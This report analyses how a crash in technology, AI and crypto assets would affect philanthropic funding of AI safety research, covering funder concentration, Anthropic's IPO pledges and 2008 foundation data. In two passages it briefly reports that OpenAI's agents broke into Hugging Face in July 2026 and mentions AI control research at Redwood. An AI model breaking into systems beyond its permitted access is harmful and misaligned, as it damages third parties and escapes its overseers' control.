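# How market crashes and the loss of major donors would affect philanthropy-funded AI safety research

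## Who pays for AI safety research and what their wealth is held in

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and harmless. It includes technical studies of how models behave, tests of whether a new model could help someone build a weapon, and policy work on laws and standards. Companies and their investors pay for most capabilities development, the work that makes AI systems more powerful. Safety research has more varied backers. Some of it takes place inside AI companies, some in government institutes, and the rest in nonprofit groups and universities that depend on philanthropy.

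Few philanthropists fund AI safety research, and most of their wealth is in technology shares, stakes in AI companies and cryptocurrency. The prices of such assets can halve within a year. A crash would make the donors poorer, and the researchers they support might then lose their jobs. Three episodes give some evidence of how likely that is: the losses of foundation endowments (the invested assets from which foundations make their grants) in 2008, the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a large funder of the field, and a sell-off of AI shares in autumn 2026. Their implications for the future depend on who the donors are now and what they own.

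### Three sources of money

Nobody has a reliable total for what AI companies spend on safety, partly because safety spending is hard to define. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company, which develops the Claude models, keeps research on safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) in-house because the work has both public benefit and commercial value. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully improves both safety and the product, so a company could record its cost under either. AI companies also have far more money available than philanthropy does. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market. One percent of that would exceed all known philanthropic giving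 to AI safety in 2025.

Governments fund testing institutes and some academic grants. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute, and in 2025 the institute opened a £15 million grant programme for outside researchers. Other countries run smaller bodies, and no one publishes a worldwide total of this spending.

Philanthropy is the easiest of the three to measure, because grantmakers list many of their grants. The larger funders gave roughly $554 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, puts philanthropic spending on climate at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024. As a rough check on the 2025 figure, that implies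 $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Since some funders more than doubled their giving between 2024 and 2025, the $554 million probably misses some money.

This half-billion dollars matters more than its size suggests, because it buys things that neither companies nor governments have much reason to buy. Coefficient's examples include Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert their safeguards; Epoch AI, which publishes data on the industry's progress; and Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on new models before release. Coefficient has also paid for MATS, a training programme which reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in AI companies and the US government. The three sources of funding are therefore connected, because companies and governments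 recruit people whom philanthropy trained and use tests it paid for.

### From a share price to a salary

Money for AI safety research can start as technology shares owned by a *donor*. The donor may give the shares to a foundation or put them into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that holds assets the donor has already given away but that have not yet reached a working charity. A *grantmaker* then decides which organisations receive the money, and they use it to pay researchers' salaries.

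In AI safety, the donor and the grantmaker are often separate bodies. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, has no staff. In an interview for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the couple rely on Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), a separate organisation that researches causes and recommends grants to them and to other donors.

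If the share loses half its price, the loss can stop at several points before it reaches the researcher.

The donor may own other assets that have not fallen, or may decide to give away a larger fraction of what is left. A foundation's *payout rate* is the share of its assets that it gives away in a year. US law requires most private foundations to distribute about 5% a year, and they can give more. Tuna said that she and Moskovitz are approaching "a spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. They can still bring gifts forward in a bad year, but they have less room to do so than someone who gives away 1% a year.

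A foundation or donor-advised fund is fully protected from a fall in a share's price if it sold the share beforehand and holds cash, but not at all if it kept the share. Canelakes notes that donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement, so money can sit in them for years whether markets are rising or falling.

The grantmaker can then draw on reserves, honour multi-year grants it has already promised, or move the cut elsewhere. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety, so it could protect safety research at the expense of the others, or cut safety research to protect them.

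Finally, the effect on an organisation depends on its *runway*, the number of months it can operate on the money it already holds. An organisation with a long runway can leave vacancies open while it looks for another funder, but one with a short runway has to lay off staff.

The *pass-through* is the percentage fall in grants divided by the percentage fall in the donors' wealth. It is one if grants fall by the same percentage as wealth, and zero if grants don't fall at all. Suppose a donor has $10 billion, with 60% in AI shares and 40% in government bonds, and gives away 4% a year, or $400 million. AI shares halve, so the donor's wealth falls by 30% to $7 billion. The donor raises the payout rate to 5% and gives $350 million. Grants have fallen by 12.5%, so the pass-through is 12.5 divided by 30, or about 0.42. Now suppose a research group has an annual budget of $8 million, all from this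 donor, and $4 million in savings. If its grant also falls by 12.5%, it loses $1 million a year, and its savings could cover the gap for four years. If the donor stops giving altogether, the savings would last six months.

The example leaves out one mechanism that can amplify a loss. Coefficient reports that many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, such as Good Ventures, so a dollar from another funder can let a grantee accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. The same should happen in reverse. If a smaller donor withdraws a dollar and the grantee keeps to its rule, it must also turn down a dollar from Good Ventures, for a total loss of two. A grantee in trouble would presumably relax the rule, though a policy group whose influence depends on looking independent might find that hard.

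### The funders

The table gives the main philanthropic funders of AI safety as they stood in mid-2026, in millions of dollars.

| Funder | Whose money it is | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Tuna and Moskovitz | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Its own investments | 30 | 100 |
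| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | 10 | no estimate |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | 0 | 4 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Donors to the fund | 3 | no estimate |
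| Total | | 554 | 1,780 |

Many of these entries are estimates, and some are little better than guesses. Coefficient's $400 million is the sum of the grants on its public website and excludes any it did not publish. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the $350 million figure assumes that the second half of 2026 will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation had announced $130 million of grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across all its causes. The share that will go to AI safety is unknown, and its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. The $10 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is a third of what it has raised in three years. About $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants went to AI.

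The table also counts some money twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, which has begun making its own grants, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. This has little effect on the totals, because the funds that pass money on are much smaller than the largest entries.

The *concentration index* is a standard measure of how far a field depends on a few funders. It is the sum of the squares of each funder's share of total funding, *H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ². A single funder gives an index of 1, and ten equal funders give 0.1. One divided by the index is the effective number of funders, which is how many equal funders would give the same index.

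In 2025 Coefficient's share of funding was 400/554, or 72%, which adds 0.521 to the index when squared. Longview's 11% adds 0.012, and all the other funders together add less than 0.01. The index is 0.54, so the effective number of funders is about 1.85, although eight were active that year.

Funding is expected to be less concentrated in 2026. Coefficient's share falls to 56%, Longview's rises to 20%, and the OpenAI Foundation enters with 14%. The squared shares sum to 0.38, which is equivalent to 2.6 equal funders. All of the decline in concentration comes from the growth of other funders, since Coefficient expects to more than double its own giving. The decline also depends on the two least certain figures in the table, those for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

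These figures count grantmakers, which works for estimating the effect of one organisation changing its mind, but less well for estimating the effect of one family losing its money. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient directed more than $200 million in 2025 from donors other than herself and Moskovitz, about a fifth of its total giving across all causes. As a purely hypothetical illustration, if the same fifth applied within AI safety and came from many small donors, the couple's share of the 2025 total would be 58%, and the effective number of funders would rise from 1.85 to about 2.8. Counting donors instead of grantmakers can also lower the effective number. Lightcone Commons would count as a new grantmaker in 2026, but much of its first money comes from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who are already in the table.

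### What the donors own

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta. He later co-founded Asana, a listed company that sells software for managing work, and has held a large stake in it. He was also among the first investors in Anthropic. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, a *New York Times* report reposted by Jacobine (2026) on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, describes his Anthropic stake as worth billions. Press accounts of the listing don't show how the couple's wealth is divided among the three companies, so outsiders can't tell how a given fall in Meta's share price would affect Good Ventures.

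According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), a spokesperson said that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore reduce the nonprofit's assets rather than the couple's own fortune. Whether the nonprofit will fund AI safety research is not public.

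Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He has long held much of his wealth in cryptocurrency. In the early 2020s he set a yearly minimum for his giving, equal to 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. If that low was 10% lower, the minimum was also 10% lower, though he often gave more than the minimum. He also holds a stake in Anthropic, whose first funding round he led.

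That round, in 2021, raised $124 million, and its investors overlap heavily with the funders of AI safety. Besides Tallinn, they included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit now called Macroscopic Ventures. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and his colleagues provided most of the $580 million raised in the next round, in 2022. Grantmakers linked to investors in the 2021 round (Coefficient, Macroscopic, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences) account for 86% of the philanthropic total for 2025 and 65% of the total expected for 2026. These percentages are a loose upper bound on how much of the funding is exposed to Anthropic, because Coefficient has other donors, Schmidt's wealth comes mostly from Google, and an early investor may have sold.

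The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its wealth is shares in that company. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, gives its stake as 26%, worth about $130 billion. Those numbers imply a value of $500 billion for the whole company, which matches the price of OpenAI's shares in autumn 2025 and is probably out of date. The foundation planned to give away $1 billion in 2026, less than 1% of $130 billion. If its shares lost half their value, the same $1 billion would still be only about 1.5% of its assets, so on paper it could get through a severe crash without cutting grants. The practical difficulty would be selling shares in a falling market, in a company that had not yet listed when Olson wrote.

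Longview advises wealthy clients and passes on most of their money, but no public record shows what those clients own. The assets behind a fifth of the money expected for 2026 are therefore unknown.

### Anthropic's founders, staff and Public Benefit Fund

The largest prospective sums come from Anthropic itself and are not in the table. They fall into three parts, each with its own rules.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Pollard valued the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The pledge is not binding. Canelakes found that Anthropic describes the pledges in its registration filing as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes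 its value by about $1.35 billion.

About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity through a matching programme. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site *TechCrunch* that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, which would bring $53 billion in matching shares at a share price of $95. Pollard reports that the match comes in Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this class carries the same economic rights as ordinary Class A shares but normally no vote, and it generally converts to Class A on sale to an outside buyer. The matching shares are therefore worth as much as ordinary shares and lose value when they do. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, describes the giving as a non-cash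 expense in the company's accounts and a cost to the other shareholders. The pledges and the match can both be made without cash, and charities receive cash only when someone sells the shares.

Most Anthropic staff cannot sell their shares yet because of a *lock-up*, a period after a company lists its shares when insiders may not sell them. For most holders it lasts up to 180 days, until the middle of May 2027, unless the company's first-quarter results end it sooner. Pollard adds that many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring. The founders must wait up to 365 days, although they can sell some of their shares after about 180 days.

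The restriction lifts in stages, which MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists from the prospectus. Up to 315 million shares belonging to current and former staff, consultants and non-founder directors could trade from the first day. Four further batches, of up to 303 million or 353 million shares each, become sellable between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027, and up to 1.7 billion more follow the annual results. These upper limits cover many kinds of holder and do not separate out shares pledged to charity. Some donors can therefore sell well before May, but others must wait and could not sell ahead of a winter crash even if they expected one.

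The third part is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026. Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval. The later filing shows a contribution of 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. If *TechCrunch* is right that the baseline is the offer price, the board could make the next addition when the shares reach about $124.50.

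The design makes the fund's value respond more to a rise in the company's value than to a fall. If the company's baseline value is *V*, the fund starts with 0.05*V*. If the company gains 50% and the board adds the extra 2%, the fund holds 7% of 1.5*V*, or 0.105*V*, a little more than double its starting value. If the company loses 50%, the fund keeps its shares and is worth 0.025*V*, half its starting value.

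The fund may not support independent safety researchers. Anthropic's examples of what it might do are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups, perhaps workers who lose income to AI. The company says its safety research will stay inside the company. Anthropic also still controls the shares, because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns, whereas donors give up control of shares they put in a donor-advised fund.

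### Money granted, promised and hoped for

Headlines about AI philanthropy combine sums that are not equally secure. Grantmakers have already granted about $554 million for 2025, plus whatever they have paid out so far in 2026. A crash can affect that money only in unusual circumstances, mainly when a donor goes bankrupt and the bankruptcy estate demands the donor's gifts back.

The promised money is larger but less certain, and some promises are more binding than others. Shares already in employees' donor-advised funds must go to charity, but with no set recipient or deadline. Anthropic's board will choose the purposes that shares in the Public Benefit Fund serve. Shares covered by the founders' pledge still belong to the founders, who may change their minds. *TechCrunch* valued the fund, the staff pledges and the match at a total of $156 billion at $95 a share, excluding the founders' pledge.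 At the share price four days later, Canelakes put the total at $144 billion. Each $1 change in the share price therefore changes the promised total by about $1.6 billion, almost three times what all AI safety philanthropy gave in 2025.

The comparison is a little unfair, because none of these promises is specifically for AI safety research. Safety researchers can only hope for a share of the money, but that share could be large. Pollard cites a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. If one percent of this reached AI safety, the field would receive $370 million a year, two thirds of the 2025 total. But the nonprofits now courting Anthropic's staff work on causes ranging from global poverty to the welfare of wild animals. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy,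 also told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

Expected funding that never arrives can still do harm, because people plan around it. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, a grantmaker in global health, to $1 billion, partly because it expected considerably more future funding. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that it might grow a lot, partly because it wants to spend faster. A safety organisation that hires on the same expectation commits now to salaries that depend on shares someone may sell next year. If the share price collapses before then, the organisation may have to lay people off even though no donor has cut a grant.

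### Several funders, one share price

The effective number of funders, 1.85 in 2025 and 2.6 in 2026, measures how exposed the field is to one funder leaving for reasons of its own. It does not account for a market crash, which can reduce several funders' wealth at once. If two donors both hold Anthropic shares, a fall in the share price makes both of them poorer, so having two donors offers little protection.

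The index can be extended to account for this. Suppose that all funders' assets are equally volatile, that every pair has the same correlation *ρ* (zero if they move independently, one if they move in lockstep), and that every funder's grants follow its assets equally closely. The variance of total funding is then proportional to *H* + *ρ*(1 − *H*). The first term is the concentration index, and the second reflects how much the funders' assets move together. The factor 1 − *H* is the sum of the products of different funders' shares, since all the shares sum to one. The reciprocal of the whole expression is the number of equal-sized, independent funders that would make total funding equally stable.

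With *ρ* at zero, the formula gives the ordinary count of funders. The other values here are illustrative, since the true correlation has to be estimated from market data. At a correlation of 0.5, the field's 2.6 funders in 2026 are equivalent to about 1.45 independent ones, and at 0.8 they are equivalent to 1.14. Recruiting more funders of the same kind can never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, which is 2 at a correlation of 0.5.

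The formula can also be applied to the money expected from Anthropic's staff. If in some future year they add $1 billion to the 2026 total, spread over thousands of donors, the effective number of funders would rise from 2.6 to about 6.5 by the ordinary count. At a correlation of 0.8, the number of independent funders would rise only from 1.14 to 1.20. Safety research would have far more money and be much less exposed to any one donor changing their mind, but its exposure to a fall in AI shares would hardly change.

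## Three views of what a crash or depression would do to safety research

A fall in AI shares would make several of the field's main donors poorer at the same time, but people disagree about how much this would harm safety research. Some expect it to lose more than AI development would, and others expect it to keep most of its funding. A third group thinks the field's exposure to AI shares is tolerable or even useful, because funding would shrink just as the danger from AI receded.

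Much of the debate has taken place on forums linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Many of the field's donors come from this movement. People in the debate rarely set out a complete argument, so the numbered premises below combine points that different people made separately.

### Safety research would be hit harder than AI development

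1. A few donors pay for most independent safety research, and they own similar assets.
2. A crash in those assets would cut several donors' wealth together, so none of them could easily make up for the others.
3. Many research groups have too little money saved to wait for a recovery.
4. If a pandemic or war caused the crash, donors would move some of their remaining money to emergency relief.
5. AI companies could turn to rich backers, and governments would protect AI work that they thought vital.
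6. Safety research would therefore lose a larger share of its funding than AI development would.

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argued for the first two premises in 2026, after chip and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion in July. He warned that if AI valuations crashed, most of the effective altruism movement's funding would fall at once, just when each donated dollar would do the most good, and only donors who had diversified would have money to give. Lewars was writing about the whole movement, which also funds global health and animal welfare, and he thought AI safety would likely be extremely well funded in 2027.

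The same worry arose after FTX failed. Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, pointed out that businesses tend to do well or badly at the same times. A small donor might reasonably gamble for a higher return if other donors would keep giving after a loss. But if all of them gamble on the same economic conditions, they may all have to cut their giving in the same year. Losing an endowment can also do more harm than never having had one because, as Wiblin noted, people build organisations and careers on the expectation of a minimum level of funding, and losing it can leave their work half-finished.

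Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI was becoming "a derivative" of AI companies' valuations, meaning that its funding would rise and fall with them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Redwood depends on funding from Coefficient, whose expected new donors depend on AI companies' stock market listings. Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that groups like Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy and that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. If philanthropy withdrew, governments might not be ready to take over.

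The number of funders has grown a little since mid-2026. The estimates for the year in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated in November, add up to about $1.85 billion. Coefficient's share is 54%, and the effective number of funders is about three. The Astralis Foundation, a newcomer, expects to give around $100 million from more than a dozen donors and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main grant round also grew, to $63 million in 2026, but $29 million of that came from Moskovitz, who was already a major donor.

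Savings can keep an organisation running when its revenue falls, as Redwood's accounts show. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that draws on tax filings, Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million over two years. At that rate it could have continued for about two more years. The drop in revenue may only reflect the timing of multi-year grants, so it doesn't prove that a donor had left.

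Redwood has since become much larger. Coefficient gave it $36 million in November 2025, and Manifund lists a grant of more than $70 million over two years that Coefficient disclosed in September 2026. As an illustration, if Redwood now spent $35 million a year and still had only $6.5 million in savings, those savings would last about ten weeks. A group that grows quickly on one donor's money can therefore become more fragile if its savings don't grow as fast as its payroll.

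There is less evidence that donors would turn to emergency relief. Coefficient can move large sums between years and causes. GiveWell reported a $175 million commitment from Coefficient for 2026, which Coefficient later raised to $1 billion. But its AI giving was also growing at the time, and nobody knows which cause it would favour if its total budget fell. A depression that pushed millions into poverty would strengthen the case for global health, as would further cuts in government aid.

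The claim that AI companies would find protectors is also thinly argued. One commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, who admitted to not following the economics of AI, suggested that Google has enough money of its own and that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody in the debate argues for government protection in even that much detail. The argument depends on the assumption that a government that sees AI as a military or economic necessity would keep paying for it in a war, while private donors to safety research would have no such obligation.

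### Opinion, policy and morale

A crash could deprive safety research of more than money. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave the fullest account of the other effects in a 2024 piece on a possible AI crash. He expected other speculative investments, including cryptocurrency, to fall along with AI shares, and thought donors' capital might halve. He still expected funding to tighten less than it had in 2023, after FTX failed, but thought the change would be noticeable and that every safety organisation should have a plan for it.

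Todd then argued that a fall in share prices could do damage well beyond the grants it removed. People who had warned loudly about AI could look like alarmists, or like people who had fallen for another bubble. Policy would be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Funding cuts would end projects and lower morale, leading to quarrels within the field and more hostile press coverage, which would lower morale further. Todd didn't think such a reaction would be rational. A halving of AI share prices might lengthen his forecast for transformative AI by a couple of years, but it would hardly change his view of how much the world should spend on AI safety.

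*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* reaches similar conclusions about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Many funders would move on after a crash, journals and journalists would lose interest, and the field would stop attracting some of the young technical people it needs. Because AI companies had used talk of danger to advertise how powerful their products were, the public might dismiss the danger as marketing.

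Other writers expect a crash to help with policy. Remmelt (2025), in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*, argued that executives short of money and attention would struggle to resist new restrictions as journalists turned against them and the public grew angry about the waste. A commenter on *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024) suggested using the lull in industry lobbying to pass controls on large models and negotiate international treaties. Todd's forecast and these hopes may each be right about different laws. After watching AI companies fail, legislators could be more eager to protect investors, workers and consumers, but less interested in rules against superhuman AI. Todd conceded that campaigners who wanted to stop AI might look better after some crashes, especially if the companies failed for reasons the campaigners had predicted.

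The charge of alarmism would probably be less convincing now than when Todd wrote. The Hugging Face break-in was a public example of AI agents doing something that safety researchers had warned about, and Berger told Smith that events were confirming predictions his colleagues made many years ago. A crash wouldn't change this evidence, but it might make people less willing to pay attention to it.

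### Safety research would keep most of its funding

1. Foundations usually cut their grants by a smaller percentage than their assets have lost.
2. Safety research costs little compared with its donors' wealth, so they could pay for it out of a much smaller fortune.
3. AI development needs far more money, and much of that comes from outside investors who can stop quickly.
4. Safety research would therefore keep most of its funding, and might lose a smaller share than AI development would.

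In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, Bouchard (2025) expected the bursting of an AI bubble to be a financial collapse orders of magnitude larger than FTX's, but firmly stated that it would not make effective altruism's funding dry up. The post gives no reasons for this claim.

After the 2008 crash, US foundations cut their grants by less than their endowments had lost. But most of those foundations had endowments meant to last indefinitely, and could average out a bad year. Moskovitz and Tuna are living donors spending down their fortune, so they can respond more or less generously than a foundation with a fixed payout rule. According to GiveWell, Coefficient made its $175 million commitment because Good Ventures had more assets available and wanted to spend them faster. A donor who wants to spend faster may keep giving through a crash, but if growth in assets helped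 raise the grants, a loss of assets could reduce them.

Whether donors can easily afford safety research depends on which donors one counts. Smith cites an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. The $1.85 billion expected for AI safety in 2026 is 0.5% of that, and would be 1% if the assets lost half their value. The donors who hold these assets could easily afford it, though they may prefer other causes.

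The research is expensive for its current donors. Smith reports that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, and Manifund puts Coefficient's allocation for catastrophic risks, which include AI, at $1 billion. If a crash cut Coefficient's total budget by a quarter, to $1.5 billion, it would have to halve its spending on everything else to protect the whole $1 billion. Coefficient might choose to do that, but it would be painful, and the people who work on its other causes would have good arguments against it.

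One view is that AI companies would lose more than safety research because they need so much more money. A contributor to *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change* argued that the end of easy money would make it harder to train advanced models, even if the technology was sound. Another commenter on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* described a possible cycle in which disappointing models lead investors to stop funding the companies, which then cut costs and release more disappointing models. A loss of confidence would also hurt safety research, but its donors, unlike investors, don't need to believe they can later sell shares at a higher price.

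Remmelt's version of this argument relied on the fact that OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing more than $5 billion a year in early 2025. It is less persuasive now that Anthropic has the money from its listing, which it keeps even if its share price falls. A fall would still reduce the value of the shares that charities hope to receive from its founders.

Even a large loss of funding might slow AI development less than expected. Companies can quickly cut spending on research and training, as one of Remmelt's commenters observed, but data centres take years to pay for themselves and would still be there. Their owners would have to rent them out cheaply. A company whose computing budget halved could buy as much computing as before if the price also halved. Remmelt worried that researchers free of pressure to release products might use the cheap computing to invent more efficient systems.

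The surviving companies could also buy the failed companies' assets, including half-built data centres, and hire their researchers. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* estimated that, without a crash, companies would be training models by 2031 with 200 to 400 times the computing power used for models at the time of the comment. A crash might cut that to as little as a third, which would still be about 70 to 130 times as much. Even if safety research lost a smaller share of its money than the AI companies did, it could still face much more powerful systems each year.

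### The exposure is tolerable or even useful

1. AI shares fall mainly when AI progress slows or disappoints investors.
2. Slower progress delays the arrival of dangerous systems, so safety research has more time and is less urgent.
3. Faster progress raises share prices, so donors have the most money when the danger is growing fastest.
4. Owning AI shares therefore does limited harm in a crash, and may improve the match between money and need.

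Investors use the term *mission hedging* for deliberately using this pattern by holding assets that gain value when a donor's cause most needs money. Todd wrote that some donors to AI safety were doing this. He called the expected delay in dangerous AI a partial "saving grace" of a crash, because a crash could hurt morale and public support without delaying AI much. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* also treats extra time as a benefit of a crash, and the largest one, but warns that funders would leave.

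*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted on an effective altruism forum, disputes the first premise. Its author argues that donors are betting on AI going smoothly, because donations are probably needed most if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, goes badly, which is also when AI shares are likely to collapse. The author rejects the counterargument that a fall in AI shares most likely means AI has turned out weaker than expected, citing "the technical evidence" without saying which evidence.

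The dispute is easier to follow if one separates the reasons why AI shares might fall.

| Why AI shares fall | What happens to the danger from AI |
|---|---|
| AI progress disappoints investors | It recedes, at least for a time |
| Cheap competitors take the profits | It changes little |
| A recession or higher interest rates depress all shares | It changes little, or recedes somewhat if investment stops |
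| AI causes serious harm, and customers, courts or governments react | It has become more pressing |

A crash clearly supports the hedging argument only if the technology itself disappoints. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* describes how rivals with free models a few months behind the leaders could limit what the leaders charge. AI might then transform the economy while its makers fail to earn back their investment. Safety donors would lose money while the systems kept improving.

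How much weight the worst case deserves can be shown with invented numbers. Let an extra dollar of safety funding be worth 1 unit of benefit today, 0.6 if AI progress has disappointed, and 3 if AI has caused serious harm but there is still time to prevent worse. Suppose that 30% of crashes have causes that leave the danger unchanged, and let *p* be the fraction caused by AI doing harm. The average value of a dollar after a crash is then

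0.6 × (0.7 − *p*) + 1 × 0.3 + 3*p* = 0.72 + 2.4*p*.

This is above 1 only if *p* is greater than about 12%. On these assumptions, the exposure hurts on balance even if nearly seven out of eight crashes have nothing to do with AI causing harm. If money would be worth only twice as much after a disaster, the threshold rises to 20%.

The forum question's objection is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, if AI goes badly enough, no one will be left to spend the money, so only disasters that leave time to respond should count. Second, a serious incident may not move share prices much. Anthropic listed at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, as Pollard reports, four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Investors evidently didn't see that failure as a reason to avoid AI companies as a whole.

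The second premise, that safety research would benefit from the delay, also has critics. *What happens if we have another AI winter* considers a long slump in AI progress and doubts that the field could use the extra time well if it had lost credibility and influence. AI companies would still aim to build AGI, so a slump might only delay it from 2030 to 2040. Ten years would give the field a lot of time if researchers kept working. But share prices can recover in months, while a dissolved research group may take years to rebuild, and some of its members will have found other careers. If AI progress resumed before the field had recovered, donors might have money again but few experienced researchers to fund.

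The number of donors who can usefully make the same bet is also limited. *When to diversify*, an analysis of how charitable donors should invest, concludes that concentrating in the companies and sectors that other donors to the same causes already own carries a large penalty. AI safety's existing donors already own a great deal of AI stock, so another donor who buys it mostly adds to the risk. The same purchase might be a useful hedge if the field's other donors held only government bonds.

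### Four questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how a donor should weigh AI safety against emergency relief, but most of it depends on four questions that evidence could help answer.

1. How closely do grants follow the assets behind them? Those who expect severe cuts need a pass-through near one, or a donor who stops giving altogether. Those who expect safety research to keep most of its money need a pass-through well below one, including among living donors who are already spending quickly.

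2. What happens to the field when it loses one large donor? If other funders replace most of the money within a few months, organisations with modest savings can survive. If the others are cautious or have suffered losses of their own, good groups may close before anyone has judged whether they deserve support.

3. Do the donors' assets fall together in a catastrophe? Meta shares, Anthropic shares and ether can move separately in an ordinary year and still collapse in the same week of a pandemic or war. For the hedging argument, the cause of the fall matters as much as its size, because the need for safety research could shrink, stay the same or grow.

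4. Would AI companies lose funding faster than safety researchers? If the donors' assets halved and the pass-through was 0.4, grants would fall by 20%. Safety research would then be hit harder only if funding for AI development fell by less than 20%.

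## How far grants fell when foundation endowments fell in 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is the best-documented case of a large fall in the assets behind charitable grants. US foundations lost about 17% of their assets that year, and early estimates showed their grants falling by 8.4% in 2009, about half the percentage fall in assets. Later figures showed grants falling by closer to 2%. Some foundations gave more after the crash, while others cut their grants by over a quarter. Most of the foundations planned to exist forever, unlike AI safety's largest donors.

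### The first estimate and the revision

The Foundation Center, a research organisation that tracked more than 75,000 US foundations, reported that their total assets fell 17.2%, from $682.2 billion in 2007 to $565.0 billion in 2008 (Lawrence and Mukai 2010, *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates*). Their grants fell from $46.8 billion in 2008 to an estimated $42.9 billion in 2009. Since the Center's records began in 1975, grants had previously fallen in only three years, each time by less than 1%.

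The asset figures came largely from annual reports and tax returns, but the 2009 figure for grants was estimated from a survey. The Center wrote to about 5,000 large and medium-sized foundations in January 2010, and 1,248 of them, which accounted for about a third of all giving, estimated what they had given. The survey left out operating foundations, which mostly run their own programmes or give away a drug company's medicines. The Center assumed that their giving fell by about 8.8%.

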